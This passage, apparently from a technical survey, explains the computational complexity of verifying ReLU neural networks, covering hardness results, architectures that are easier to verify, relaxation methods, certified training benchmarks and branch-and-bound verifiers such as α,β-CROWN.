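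The classes W[1], W[2] and so on measure how far a problem is from being FPT. They are defined through the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can output true when exactly k of its inputs are true. A gate is large if it has at least three inputs, and the weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. A problem belongs to W[t] if we can translate it into this circuit problem for circuits of weft t and bounded depth, in FPT time and with a k that depends only on the original problem's parameter. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] can be translated into it in the same way.

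The standard example for W[1] is Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all connected to each other. The problem of the 300 Facebook friends is Clique with k = 300. The circuit for Clique has an input for each vertex. For each pair of vertices without an edge, a small gate checks that we have not chosen both, and one large AND gate combines the results. Every path passes through only that one large gate, so the weft is 1. Trying all sets of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about n^k steps, and most theorists believe that Clique is not FPT. This belief, written FPT ≠ W[1], is the counterpart of P ≠ NP in parameterized complexity. If it is true, positivity is not FPT in d, even for networks with one hidden layer.

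The proof starts from a version of Clique in which each vertex has one of k colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex of that colour. It cannot have one input per vertex, because the number of inputs must stay at about k however large the graph is.

Each vertex gets a whole number from a Sidon set, such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21}, in which no two pairs of members have the same sum. Suppose the red vertices are numbered 1 and 2, the blue ones 4 and 8, and the green ones 13 and 21. If the red and blue inputs add up to 9, they can only stand for vertices 1 and 8, so a network can recognise an edge from a single sum.

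It does so with narrow spikes, each made of three ReLUs. For a vertex with number w,

ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1)

equals 1 at x = w and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. Every colour contributes such a spike at each of its vertices. Every pair of colours contributes a spike, twice as wide, wherever the sum of the two inputs matches an edge. The network adds everything up. With three colours there are three vertex terms and three edge terms, each at most 1, so the output reaches 6 if the graph has a triangle of three colours. If the output is above 5 anywhere, all six terms are positive there. Each input is then within 1/8 of some vertex's number, each sum is within 1/4 of the corresponding edge's number, and the three vertices form a triangle. So without a triangle the maximum is at most 5, and subtracting 5 from the output turns the graph question into positivity.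 For k colours the graph becomes a network with k inputs and 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons, where |V| and |E| are the numbers of vertices and edges.

Deeper networks are harder to verify because, after a first hidden layer has decoded the k inputs, each further layer can compute one more level of large AND or OR gates. Deciding injectivity also stops being FPT once the network has a second hidden layer, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

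Fixing the number of inputs and letting the depth grow doesn't make verification tractable either. Positivity is NP-hard for networks with one input, and W[t]-hard for every t when the parameter is the number of layers. A few questions do become easy, such as whether a one-input network can output every real number. The answer depends only on the network's behaviour far from zero, so it is enough to set all the biases to zero, evaluate the network at 1 and −1, and check whether the two outputs have opposite signs. The running example outputs 1 at both points, so it cannot output every real number.

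Froese and colleagues also asked how close to optimal region enumeration is. W[1]-hardness makes a running time of f(d) · N^c unlikely, but does not rule out something like N^√d. For a network with 16 inputs and 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer, this would reduce 10⁴⁸ steps to 10¹². To exclude such algorithms, they used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) time. Under ETH, no algorithm decides positivity in f(d) · N^(o(d)) time, where o(d) means any exponent that grows more slowly than d. Enumeration would then be essentially the best possible method. Their extended paper is dated 3 September 2026, and ETH was refuted less than two months later.

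### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The theorems about neural networks described here do not rely on either of the two long-used hardness assumptions that Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted in early October 2026, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. One assumption was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a road network takes about n³ steps. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

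ETH does. On 26 October OpenAI released a 3-SAT algorithm that refutes it, and Anthropic independently released another within days. Both take

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, and that is enough. By the end of November there was a simpler refutation as well, which John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described on his blog.

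Subexponential 3-SAT algorithms of this type will not make any verifier run faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that they cannot beat the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, which is far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster algorithm for other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples where the solution must be a connected part of a graph. The natural translation of these problems into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the speedup. Translating a ReLU network directly into 3-SAT would lose the speedup in the same way if each neuron's value needed many bits.

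If ETH is false, the NP-hardness and W[ℓ−1]-hardness results still hold, because their reductions don't rely on it. FPT ≠ W[1] would also remain plausible, although ETH, which implies it, would no longer be a reason to believe it. Unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm for positivity has a running time whose exponent stays constant as d grows.

The claim that enumeration is essentially optimal needs a new supporting assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* describes one that Szeider proposed after the refutation. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row of a k × k grid of vertices. Trying every choice takes kᵏ = 2^(k log k) steps, and Szeider's hypothesis is that no algorithm improves the exponent to o(k log k). This rules out f(k) · n^(o(k)) time for Clique, for any computable function f. The same bound holds for the coloured version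 of Clique, since we can make one copy of the graph in each colour without changing k. The reduction by Froese and colleagues then extends the bound to networks. Enumeration is therefore still essentially optimal if Szeider's hypothesis holds, but the hypothesis is only weeks old and few people have tried to disprove it.

An older conjecture can replace ETH as the basis for the 2ᵏ bound on switching neurons. In 1990 Stearns and Hunt conjectured that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they save less than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues show how to convert many ETH-based bounds into slightly weaker ones based on this conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Applying their theorem to Soltanalian's network, which has four ReLUs per clause, shows that no exact verifier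 can reduce 2ᵏ to, say, 2^(k^0.99) if the hypothesis is true.

The replacement assumptions, Szeider's hypothesis and the Satisfiability Hypothesis, have much the same kind of support as the three that fell. Bill Gasarch discussed why people had believed those three in a note he wrote about two years ago and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and he considered this a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the failed attempts to find one. He knew of no comparable theorem for 3SUM, shortest paths or ETH, so he had little to go on besides failed attempts. I would therefore put more weight on the W[ℓ−1]-hardness theorem than on any exact exponent.

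### Narrow networks

Width is the remaining dimension to restrict. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider networks with one input between 0 and 1, any number of layers, and only a few neurons in each layer.

Verification is easy at width 1 because each layer computes a function that never rises or never falls, and composing such functions gives another one. The output's minimum and maximum therefore occur at the endpoints x = 0 and x = 1, so evaluating the network at those two points gives its whole range. At width 2, the tent network already has exponentially many pieces, too many to enumerate efficiently, but nobody knows whether some other method would work. At width 4, the problem is NP-complete.

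| Width | Inputs restricted to valid encodings | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The "valid encodings" come from the way the proof packs a whole 3-SAT assignment into one number. Each variable becomes a digit in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes

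1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64

The encoding uses only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, so numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½ and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs the gap between these ranges to change gradually from one value to the other. Ordinary binary digits leave no gap, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½. The network reads the digits one after another, checks the clauses as it goes, and needs only three neurons per layer.

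But a verifier must consider every x in [0, 1], including those in the gaps between valid encodings. There the digit reader may output a value halfway between true and false, and clauses could appear to be satisfied when no true/false assignment satisfies them. The network cannot first round x to a valid encoding, because a continuous function from an interval to a set of isolated points must be constant.

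Bournez and colleagues get around this by measuring the error with a small network of width 2. Applied n times in a row, this network outputs zero only when x is very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings. These points are arranged like the early stages of the Cantor set, the fractal produced by repeatedly removing the middle of every interval, and each application handles one level of the pattern. A fourth neuron carries the error through the rest of the network, and the final layer combines it with the clause count so that an invalid input cannot be mistaken for a satisfying assignment. The layers that check n variables in m clauses can magnify small differences by a factor of around 4^(mn), so the error must remain detectable despite this magnification, using weights short enough to write down in polynomial time.

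Very deep networks often repeat a similar block many times, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the extreme case, one block of width 4 that runs on its own output. The input may encode an endless string of digits, so the error check can't finish in advance. The fourth neuron checks one digit at each step and permanently marks the run as invalid if it finds a wrong one. Deciding whether the block can reach a forbidden set within T steps is NP-complete if T is at most polynomial in the size of the problem instance (formally, if T is written in unary). If T is written in binary, it can be exponentially large, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the class like NP but with exponentially long certificates. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable.

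The NEXP result means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this version of the problem, even if P = NP, because NEXP is provably larger than P. Every other lower bound on running time in this section depends on an unproved assumption.

With smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and GELU, verification is NP-complete at a slightly larger width, 6, even when the verifier may give either answer in borderline cases.

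### How many regions do trained networks have?

These lower bounds apply to the worst network of a given size, and a typical network may have far fewer regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick (2019) proved that a network with random initial weights has, on average, at most about as many regions as its total number of neurons raised to the power d. The exponent does not depend on depth. They also found that the number of regions in small networks stayed close to this estimate during training, even when the networks had to memorise their training data.

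For three hidden layers of 100 neurons and two inputs, the estimate is 300², or 90,000 pieces, while the layer-by-layer bound allows 1.3 × 10¹¹. So the tent network, with its exponential number of pieces, is not typical. But the number of inputs, d, is still in the exponent. With ten inputs the estimate is about 6 × 10²⁴, and for an image classifier it is more pieces than any computer could enumerate.

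For a verifier, the number of regions in the whole input space matters less than the number inside X. If X is a small ball around one image, most neurons may never switch inside it, so the 2ᵏ bound can be small even when the total number of regions is very large. Training can change k, because k depends on the weights as well as on the size of the ball.

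## Which networks can be designed or trained to be easy to verify?

The results so far take the network as fixed, but an engineer who is still choosing the network can make it easier to verify. Some architectures reduce checking a property to a handful of calculations, and some training methods give an ordinary ReLU network weights that a fast, one-sided check can handle. However, the restricted architectures cannot compute every function, and networks trained for provable robustness still misclassify about half of the images in a standard benchmark of small colour photographs.

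### Monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising any input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. If each input has its own lower and upper limit, a monotone function is largest when every input is at its upper limit and smallest when every input is at its lower limit. Two runs of a monotone network therefore give its exact range, however many inputs and layers it has.

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow only non-negative weights, so that every layer preserves order. Monotonicity should be built into the design because checking it afterwards is coNP-complete for general ReLU networks, as in Wurm's risk-score example.

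The running example, which computes |x|, falls and then rises, so no monotone network can compute it. ReLU networks with non-negative weights are further limited to convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. A score that rises and then levels off is monotone but not convex, so these networks cannot compute it. The two-run check also works poorly for classifiers with several labels. The winning label depends on the differences between scores, and the difference between two monotone scores need not be monotone.

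### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network may have any weights in its first layer but only non-negative weights after that. The function it computes is always convex. The running example is input-convex because both of its output weights are 1.

Proving a lower limit, f(x) ≥ c, takes polynomial time for these networks. The verifier replaces each equation h = ReLU(z) with the two inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, then minimises the output by solving a linear program. Making any h larger than ReLU(z) cannot lower the output, because the later weights are non-negative, so the linear program finds the network's true minimum.

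Upper limits on an input-convex network's output are still hard to verify. A convex function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The hard networks built from copies of the running example, one for each link in a graph, are input-convex. Such a network has one input per point in the graph and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the links. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of links one can cut by dividing the points into two groups, and finding that number is NP-hard.

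Input-convexity also makes some Lipschitz constants easy to compute. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The L1 constant measures the input change by adding up the changes in all the coordinates, while the L∞ constant uses the largest change in any one coordinate. Both constants are hard to compute for general ReLU networks. Froese and colleagues proved that, for input-convex networks with d inputs, solving 2d linear programs gives the L1 constant and solving 2^d gives the L∞ constant.

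The proof uses the fact that a convex piecewise linear function is the maximum of several affine functions. The L1 constant is the largest absolute value of any entry in their slope vectors. There may be exponentially many slope vectors, but a short list of linear inequalities with some extra variables describes them all, so a linear program can maximise or minimise one entry at a time. With the biases set to zero, the optimal value of each program is, up to sign, the network's output at a point with 1 or −1 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. For f(x, y) = |x| + |y|, all four such outputs are 1, so the L1 constant is 1. The L∞ constant requires the outputs at all points whose coordinates are each 1 or −1. In this example those outputs are all 2, so the L∞ constant is 2.

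An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. Computing the L1 constant would take 6,144 linear programs, and computing the L∞ constant would take 2³⁰⁷². Unfortunately, work on image robustness mostly uses L∞, which allows every pixel to change by up to ε.

As with monotonicity, designers do better to build convexity in from the start than to test for it afterwards. Froese and colleagues show that for a network with one hidden layer, testing for convexity takes polynomial time. With two hidden layers it is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, and with more it is harder still. Convexity also restricts what the network can decide. If "safe" means a score below some threshold, then every input on the line segment between two safe inputs must also be safe.

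### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A known Lipschitz constant gives a robustness proof for any single image almost for free. Suppose a classifier gives each label a score, and moving the input by a distance r changes each score by at most Lr. Let m be the margin at an image, meaning the gap between the highest score and the next. After a move of length r, the top score has fallen by at most Lr and any rival has risen by at most Lr. The gap is still at least m − 2Lr, so the label cannot change as long as

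r < m/(2L)

If the top two class scores are 5 and 3 and each score has Lipschitz constant L = 1, the label cannot change within a distance of 1 from the input. Running the network once gives the gap between the scores, which together with L determines this distance.

We can verify the running example the same way. The slope of |x| never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so L = 1. The output at x = 0 is 0, and every point of [−1, 1] is within 1 of x = 0, so the output never exceeds 1 on this interval and the specification f(x) ≤ 1.5 holds.

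Finding a good L is difficult. An easy upper bound to compute is the product of the layers' stretch factors, where a layer's stretch factor is the most it can lengthen a vector. This bound holds because ReLU never magnifies differences. In the running example each layer has a stretch factor of √2, so the bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. Such overestimates multiply from layer to layer. Designers therefore often build every layer with a stretch factor of at most 1, which ensures that L ≤ 1 for the whole network.

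ReLU works poorly under the restriction that no layer may stretch distances. With one hidden layer, the largest multiple of |x| that a ReLU network can then compute is |x|/2. A network with a sorting activation can compute |x| exactly. Its first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, and the activation sorts them in descending order, giving |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. An output layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then returns |x|, and neither layer stretches distances. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) notes that Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks with sorting activations can approximate every function whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

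The remaining loss of expressiveness comes from the Lipschitz bound. If two similar images have different labels, a function whose output changes slowly can give them only small margins, so the provable radius around each is small. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, a probabilistic method, give the best certified results when the change to the input is measured in L2, or straight-line, distance. LipNeXt, a Lipschitz design from 2026, extends the approach to models with a billion parameters.

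### Binarised networks and decision diagrams

In a binarised network, each weight is +1 or −1, and each neuron outputs one of two values. If the inputs are also bits, a neuron counts how many match its weights and switches on when the count reaches a threshold.

A decision diagram is a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and ends at "yes" or "no". For a single neuron, the diagram only has to track a running count, which has at most i + 1 possible values after i bits. A neuron with 100 input bits therefore needs at most 5,050 decision boxes, although there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations of those bits.

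If someone can compile a whole network into a diagram of manageable size, many exact questions about the network become easy to answer. The smallest number of bit flips that changes the network's output is the length of the shortest path to the other output, where an arrow has length 1 if it disagrees with the actual input and 0 otherwise. We can also count the inputs that lead to "yes" by working backwards from the end of the diagram and adding up the paths. For example, a neuron that needs at least two matches out of three switches on for four of the eight possible inputs. If all three bits match, it takes two flips to switch it off.

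Compiling a network into a diagram is the step that takes the most computation. A diagram for ten neurons that read the same 100 bits may have to track ten counts at once, which allows up to 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, combinations. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can avoid such growth for every network. If neurons may ignore some of their inputs, a network can check a 3-SAT formula using one neuron per clause and a final neuron that requires all of them. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some path in the diagram leads to "yes", which is easy to check once the diagram is built.

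Reducing each weight to a single bit usually lowers accuracy, and the inputs have to be bits or a coarse encoding of real numbers. But the arithmetic uses only whole numbers, so the proof applies to the network as it actually runs, without the rounding problem that affects proofs about real-valued networks.

### Interval and triangle bounds

An alternative is to keep the ordinary ReLU architecture and look for weights that suit a fast, sound check. The fastest in common use is interval propagation, which starts with lower and upper bounds on each input and computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer has weight matrix W and bias b, and its inputs lie in a box with centre c and radius vector r (one entry per coordinate), then the outputs of its linear part lie in a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The method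 then applies ReLU to both ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network.

This is the crude method that gave the running example an upper limit of 2 and so could not prove f(x) ≤ 1.5. It does not account for the fact that the two neurons take the same input x and can never both output 1. For the same reason, intervals put x − x between −1 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1.

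The triangle relaxation keeps some of this information. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together the inequalities describe a triangle, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph. For the running example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are

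ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Their sum is 1 for every x, so f(x) ≤ 1, and the specification holds. Triangles happen to give the exact maximum here. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proved that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has a one-hidden-layer network for which triangles are exact.

Tighter bounds take more computation. Relaxing each ReLU to a triangle produces a linear program, and a verifier may have to solve two more linear programs for each hidden neuron to find its bounds l and u. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN compromise by keeping one line above and one line below each ReLU. They substitute these lines backwards through the layers, so they do not have to solve a linear program.

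### Accurate networks that intervals can verify

The result of interval propagation depends on how a network computes a function, not only on the function itself. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give two ReLU networks for the same function, which equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. For inputs in [0, 1], interval propagation returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

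For every continuous function f on a bounded, closed set of inputs, there is provably a ReLU network that approximates f and has nearly exact interval bounds. For any error δ > 0, the network can be chosen so that its interval bounds are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in that set. A box may be a single point, so the network also approximates f itself to within δ.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each. The subnetwork should output 1 where f is above the slice and 0 where f is below it. It does this by adding up "bumps", each equal to 1 on one box of a fine grid and falling quickly to 0 outside. It then cuts off any excess over 1 with the formula

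1 − ReLU(1 − s)

where s is the sum of the bumps. If f is well above the slice on an input box B, one of the bumps covers all of B, and intervals give exactly 1 for it. The other bumps can only add to the sum, so after clipping the interval is exactly [1, 1]. Intervals lose precision only in slices near the minimum or maximum of f on B. At most two slices affect each end, so the error is at most δ.

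*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid, tanh and ELU. The construction only requires a function that rises from one limit to another, because multiplying its input by a large number makes it resemble a sudden step. ReLU has no upper limit, but it can be composed into a function that does, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1.

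So in principle, any accurate and robust network has a counterpart that is just as accurate and can be proved robust using intervals. But the proof does not give a practical way to build it. For CIFAR-10, even a grid with two cells per dimension would have 2³⁰⁷² cells. Building the counterpart also requires knowing in which boxes f stays above each slice, so converting an existing network this way would require verifying it first. Baader, Mirman and Vechev say that they offer no training method.

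Wang and colleagues show that a cleverer construction would not solve the problem in general. For networks whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1, answering "½" for both the minimum and maximum output is always within ½ of the true values, but guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose maximum is close to 1 if some assignment makes the formula true and close to 0 otherwise. A fast way to convert every network into an interval-friendly one would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, because a single interval calculation on the converted network would distinguish the two cases.

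This rules out an efficient converter that works on every network, unless P = NP. Training could still find good networks for particular tasks, since it does not have to reproduce an arbitrary network.

### What intervals cannot do

Interval bounds can come arbitrarily close to the truth, but in some very simple cases they cannot be exact. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, where −2 and 2 should get a negative output and 0 a positive one. The midpoints between neighbours are −1 and 1, so the best possible classifier gives every input less than 1 away from a point the same sign as that point. A network with one hidden layer can do this, but no ReLU network of any size allows intervals to prove it for all such inputs around all three points.

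A classifier that is correct at all these distances must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, the interval computed for some box strictly between them includes that output. Here the interval computed for some box strictly inside (−1, 1) includes 0, although the true output there is always positive, so the proof of robustness fails on that box.

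This is compatible with the existence theorem. For any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network has an interval proof at all three points, but no single network has such a proof for every radius below 1.

The restriction is more serious for networks with only one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart on a line and have alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at radius α once there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. That is nine points for a radius of 0.5, and 25 for a radius of 0.1, which is a twentieth of the spacing. Depth helps because a second ReLU can clip the overestimate from the first.

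### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, found that it was often not tight enough. They showed that a wide range of existing methods could do no better than the optimal convex relaxation of each layer, which for ReLU networks is the triangle relaxation. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that relaxation exactly for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

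Solving the relaxation exactly gave only slightly better results than an existing fast method. For each image, the relaxation gives a radius within which the label cannot change, and an attack that searches for misclassified images gives a radius at which the label does change. The attack radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large. The true limit is between the two, and better algorithms for solving the same relaxation would do little to narrow that range.

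Baader, Müller and colleagues found that triangles fail even on the larger of two numbers. A ReLU network can compute it as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle's upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. They proved that no other finite ReLU network for this function gives exact triangle bounds on every box. Near a typical point on the line x = y, each neuron either switches exactly on that line or doesn't switch at all. There, even a deep network can be replaced by a linear term plus a single ReLU without loosening the triangle bounds, and the bounds for that simpler network are inexact, as in the example above.

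This failure is strange because max(x, y) is monotone, so evaluating it at two corners gives its exact range. The failure also implies that no network with non-negative weights can compute max(x, y), since intervals are exact for all such networks and triangles are at least as precise.

A multi-neuron relaxation considers several neurons together. In the max example, it uses y as well as x − y to bound the ReLU, which gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y gives the correct maximum of 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that the barrier remains however many neurons are relaxed together, although researchers had hoped that relaxing enough of them might remove it.

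Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer maps them to pairs (u₁, u₂) in a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The output's smallest value on the reachable pairs is 1. But a convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Any method that relaxes one layer at a time must include this unreachable point, so it cannot prove that the output is at least ½. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

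Treating several layers together does not remove the problem. If a relaxation treats any fixed fraction of the layers together, short of all of them, Mao and colleagues can insert enough layers that do nothing between the two halves of the network to keep the relaxation from relating them. The result also covers sigmoid and tanh networks, and they formalised all their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

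Multi-neuron relaxations have an advantage over triangle relaxations. For every continuous piecewise linear function and every convex input region with flat sides, some ReLU network computes the function and allows the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation to find its exact range. The proof takes any network for the function and adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so using this construction requires already knowing those values. Combining relaxations with case splitting gives a more practical benefit. Mao and colleagues prove that, under their stopping rules, the worst-case number of cases for the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation is never higher than for a single-neuron one, and is sometimes exponentially lower.

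### Training networks for provable robustness

Certified training is meant to produce networks that can be verified with little computation. For each training image, it propagates intervals through the network to bound the label scores for all images within ε. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case, in which the right label's score is at its lower bound and the other scores are at their upper bounds. If the right label still has the highest score in this case, the interval calculation has already proved robustness for that image.

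*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that training based on intervals currently works best, although one would expect tighter relaxations to give better networks. Baader, Müller and colleagues describe an explanation that Jovanović and colleagues proposed in 2022. With tighter relaxations, the quantity that training minimises can jump or react too strongly when the weights change, which makes it hard to optimise. Intervals avoid both problems, but they constrain the weights so heavily that accuracy falls.

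Researchers report a trained network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly, and its certified accuracy, which is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the correct label. The table gives some results from *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained networks with the main methods under the same conditions. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every pixel may change by up to ε. TAPS and STAPS combine interval bounds with attacks during training.

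| Dataset | ε | Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | STAPS | 99.15% | 98.38% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | intervals | 98.55% | 93.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | TAPS | 49.82% | 34.89% |

The MNIST results are impressive because an ε of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by almost a third of the full brightness range. On CIFAR-10, each pixel can change by only about 3 per cent of that range, yet there are proofs for barely a third of the images. A network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust and score 10 per cent on both measures.

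Progress on CIFAR-10 at this ε was slow. Baader, Mirman and Vechev give the best certified accuracy reported by 2019 as 32.04 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 49.49 per cent. The TAPS network improved on each figure by less than three percentage points. In 2019, ordinary networks had a clean accuracy above 95 per cent, and some networks withstood known attacks on more than half of the images. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from requiring robustness, and the rest from requiring a proof of it.

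The size of the networks and the difficulty of training them seem more likely causes of the gap than the limits of interval arithmetic, which Mirman and colleagues argue help to explain it. Those limits rule out exact bounds, but the existence theorem allows bounds arbitrarily close to exact. Two papers from 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, try to improve training by having the network learn from another one that already resists attacks. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but leave developing a practical algorithm to future work.

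## How well do verifiers work in practice?

In 2017 the best verifier could take hours to check a network of 300 neurons. By 2026 several tools could check the same networks in seconds, and one had proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But verifiers still run out of time on many smaller networks and occasionally give wrong answers, and none can handle a whole language model.

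### From hours to seconds

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small ReLU networks. Each network has 300 neurons. Its five inputs include the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and its five outputs are scores, one for each possible piece of advice.

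Reluplex was the first tool to verify these networks. One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, taking 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex could also take several hours to find the smallest input change that alters such a network's answer at a single point.

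Three hundred neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns, yet Reluplex needed only about 37,000 splits per network. After splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, its developers could often show that none of the others could switch between on and off.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 queries about the same 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools answered all 186, and one of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since these tools ran on a graphics processor (GPU).

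### Branch and bound

The best tools combine fast bounds with case splitting, a method called branch and bound. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021. To see how it works, suppose we want to prove that f(x) ≥ −0.5 for the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1].

Tools usually begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample. If it fails, the verifier computes a bound with CROWN's method, which replaces each ReLU with an upper and a lower line. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1, where z is the number entering the ReLU. In the example this gives

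f(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on [−1, 1] is −|α₁ − α₂|. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the bound is −1, which is too low to prove the property. But every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Any two equal slopes raise the bound to 0, which is the true minimum.

On larger networks even the best slopes may not be enough. The verifier then picks a neuron that might switch and considers its two states separately. In the example, if the first neuron is active, then x ≥ 0 and f(x) = x. The verifier still has to make use of the condition x ≥ 0, because the minimum of x over the whole interval is −1. Here it could simply shrink the interval, but a condition on a neuron deep inside a network rarely corresponds to a simple range of inputs. α,β-CROWN instead subtracts a multiple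 of the condition. If x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0, then

f(x) ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x

and setting β = 1 gives a bound of 0. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, this avoids solving a linear program for every case, and a GPU can bound thousands of cases at once.

The verifier discards each case in which the bound proves the property and splits the others again. It returns "safe" when no cases remain, "unsafe" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it runs out of time. For networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting the neurons.

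### The 2026 competition

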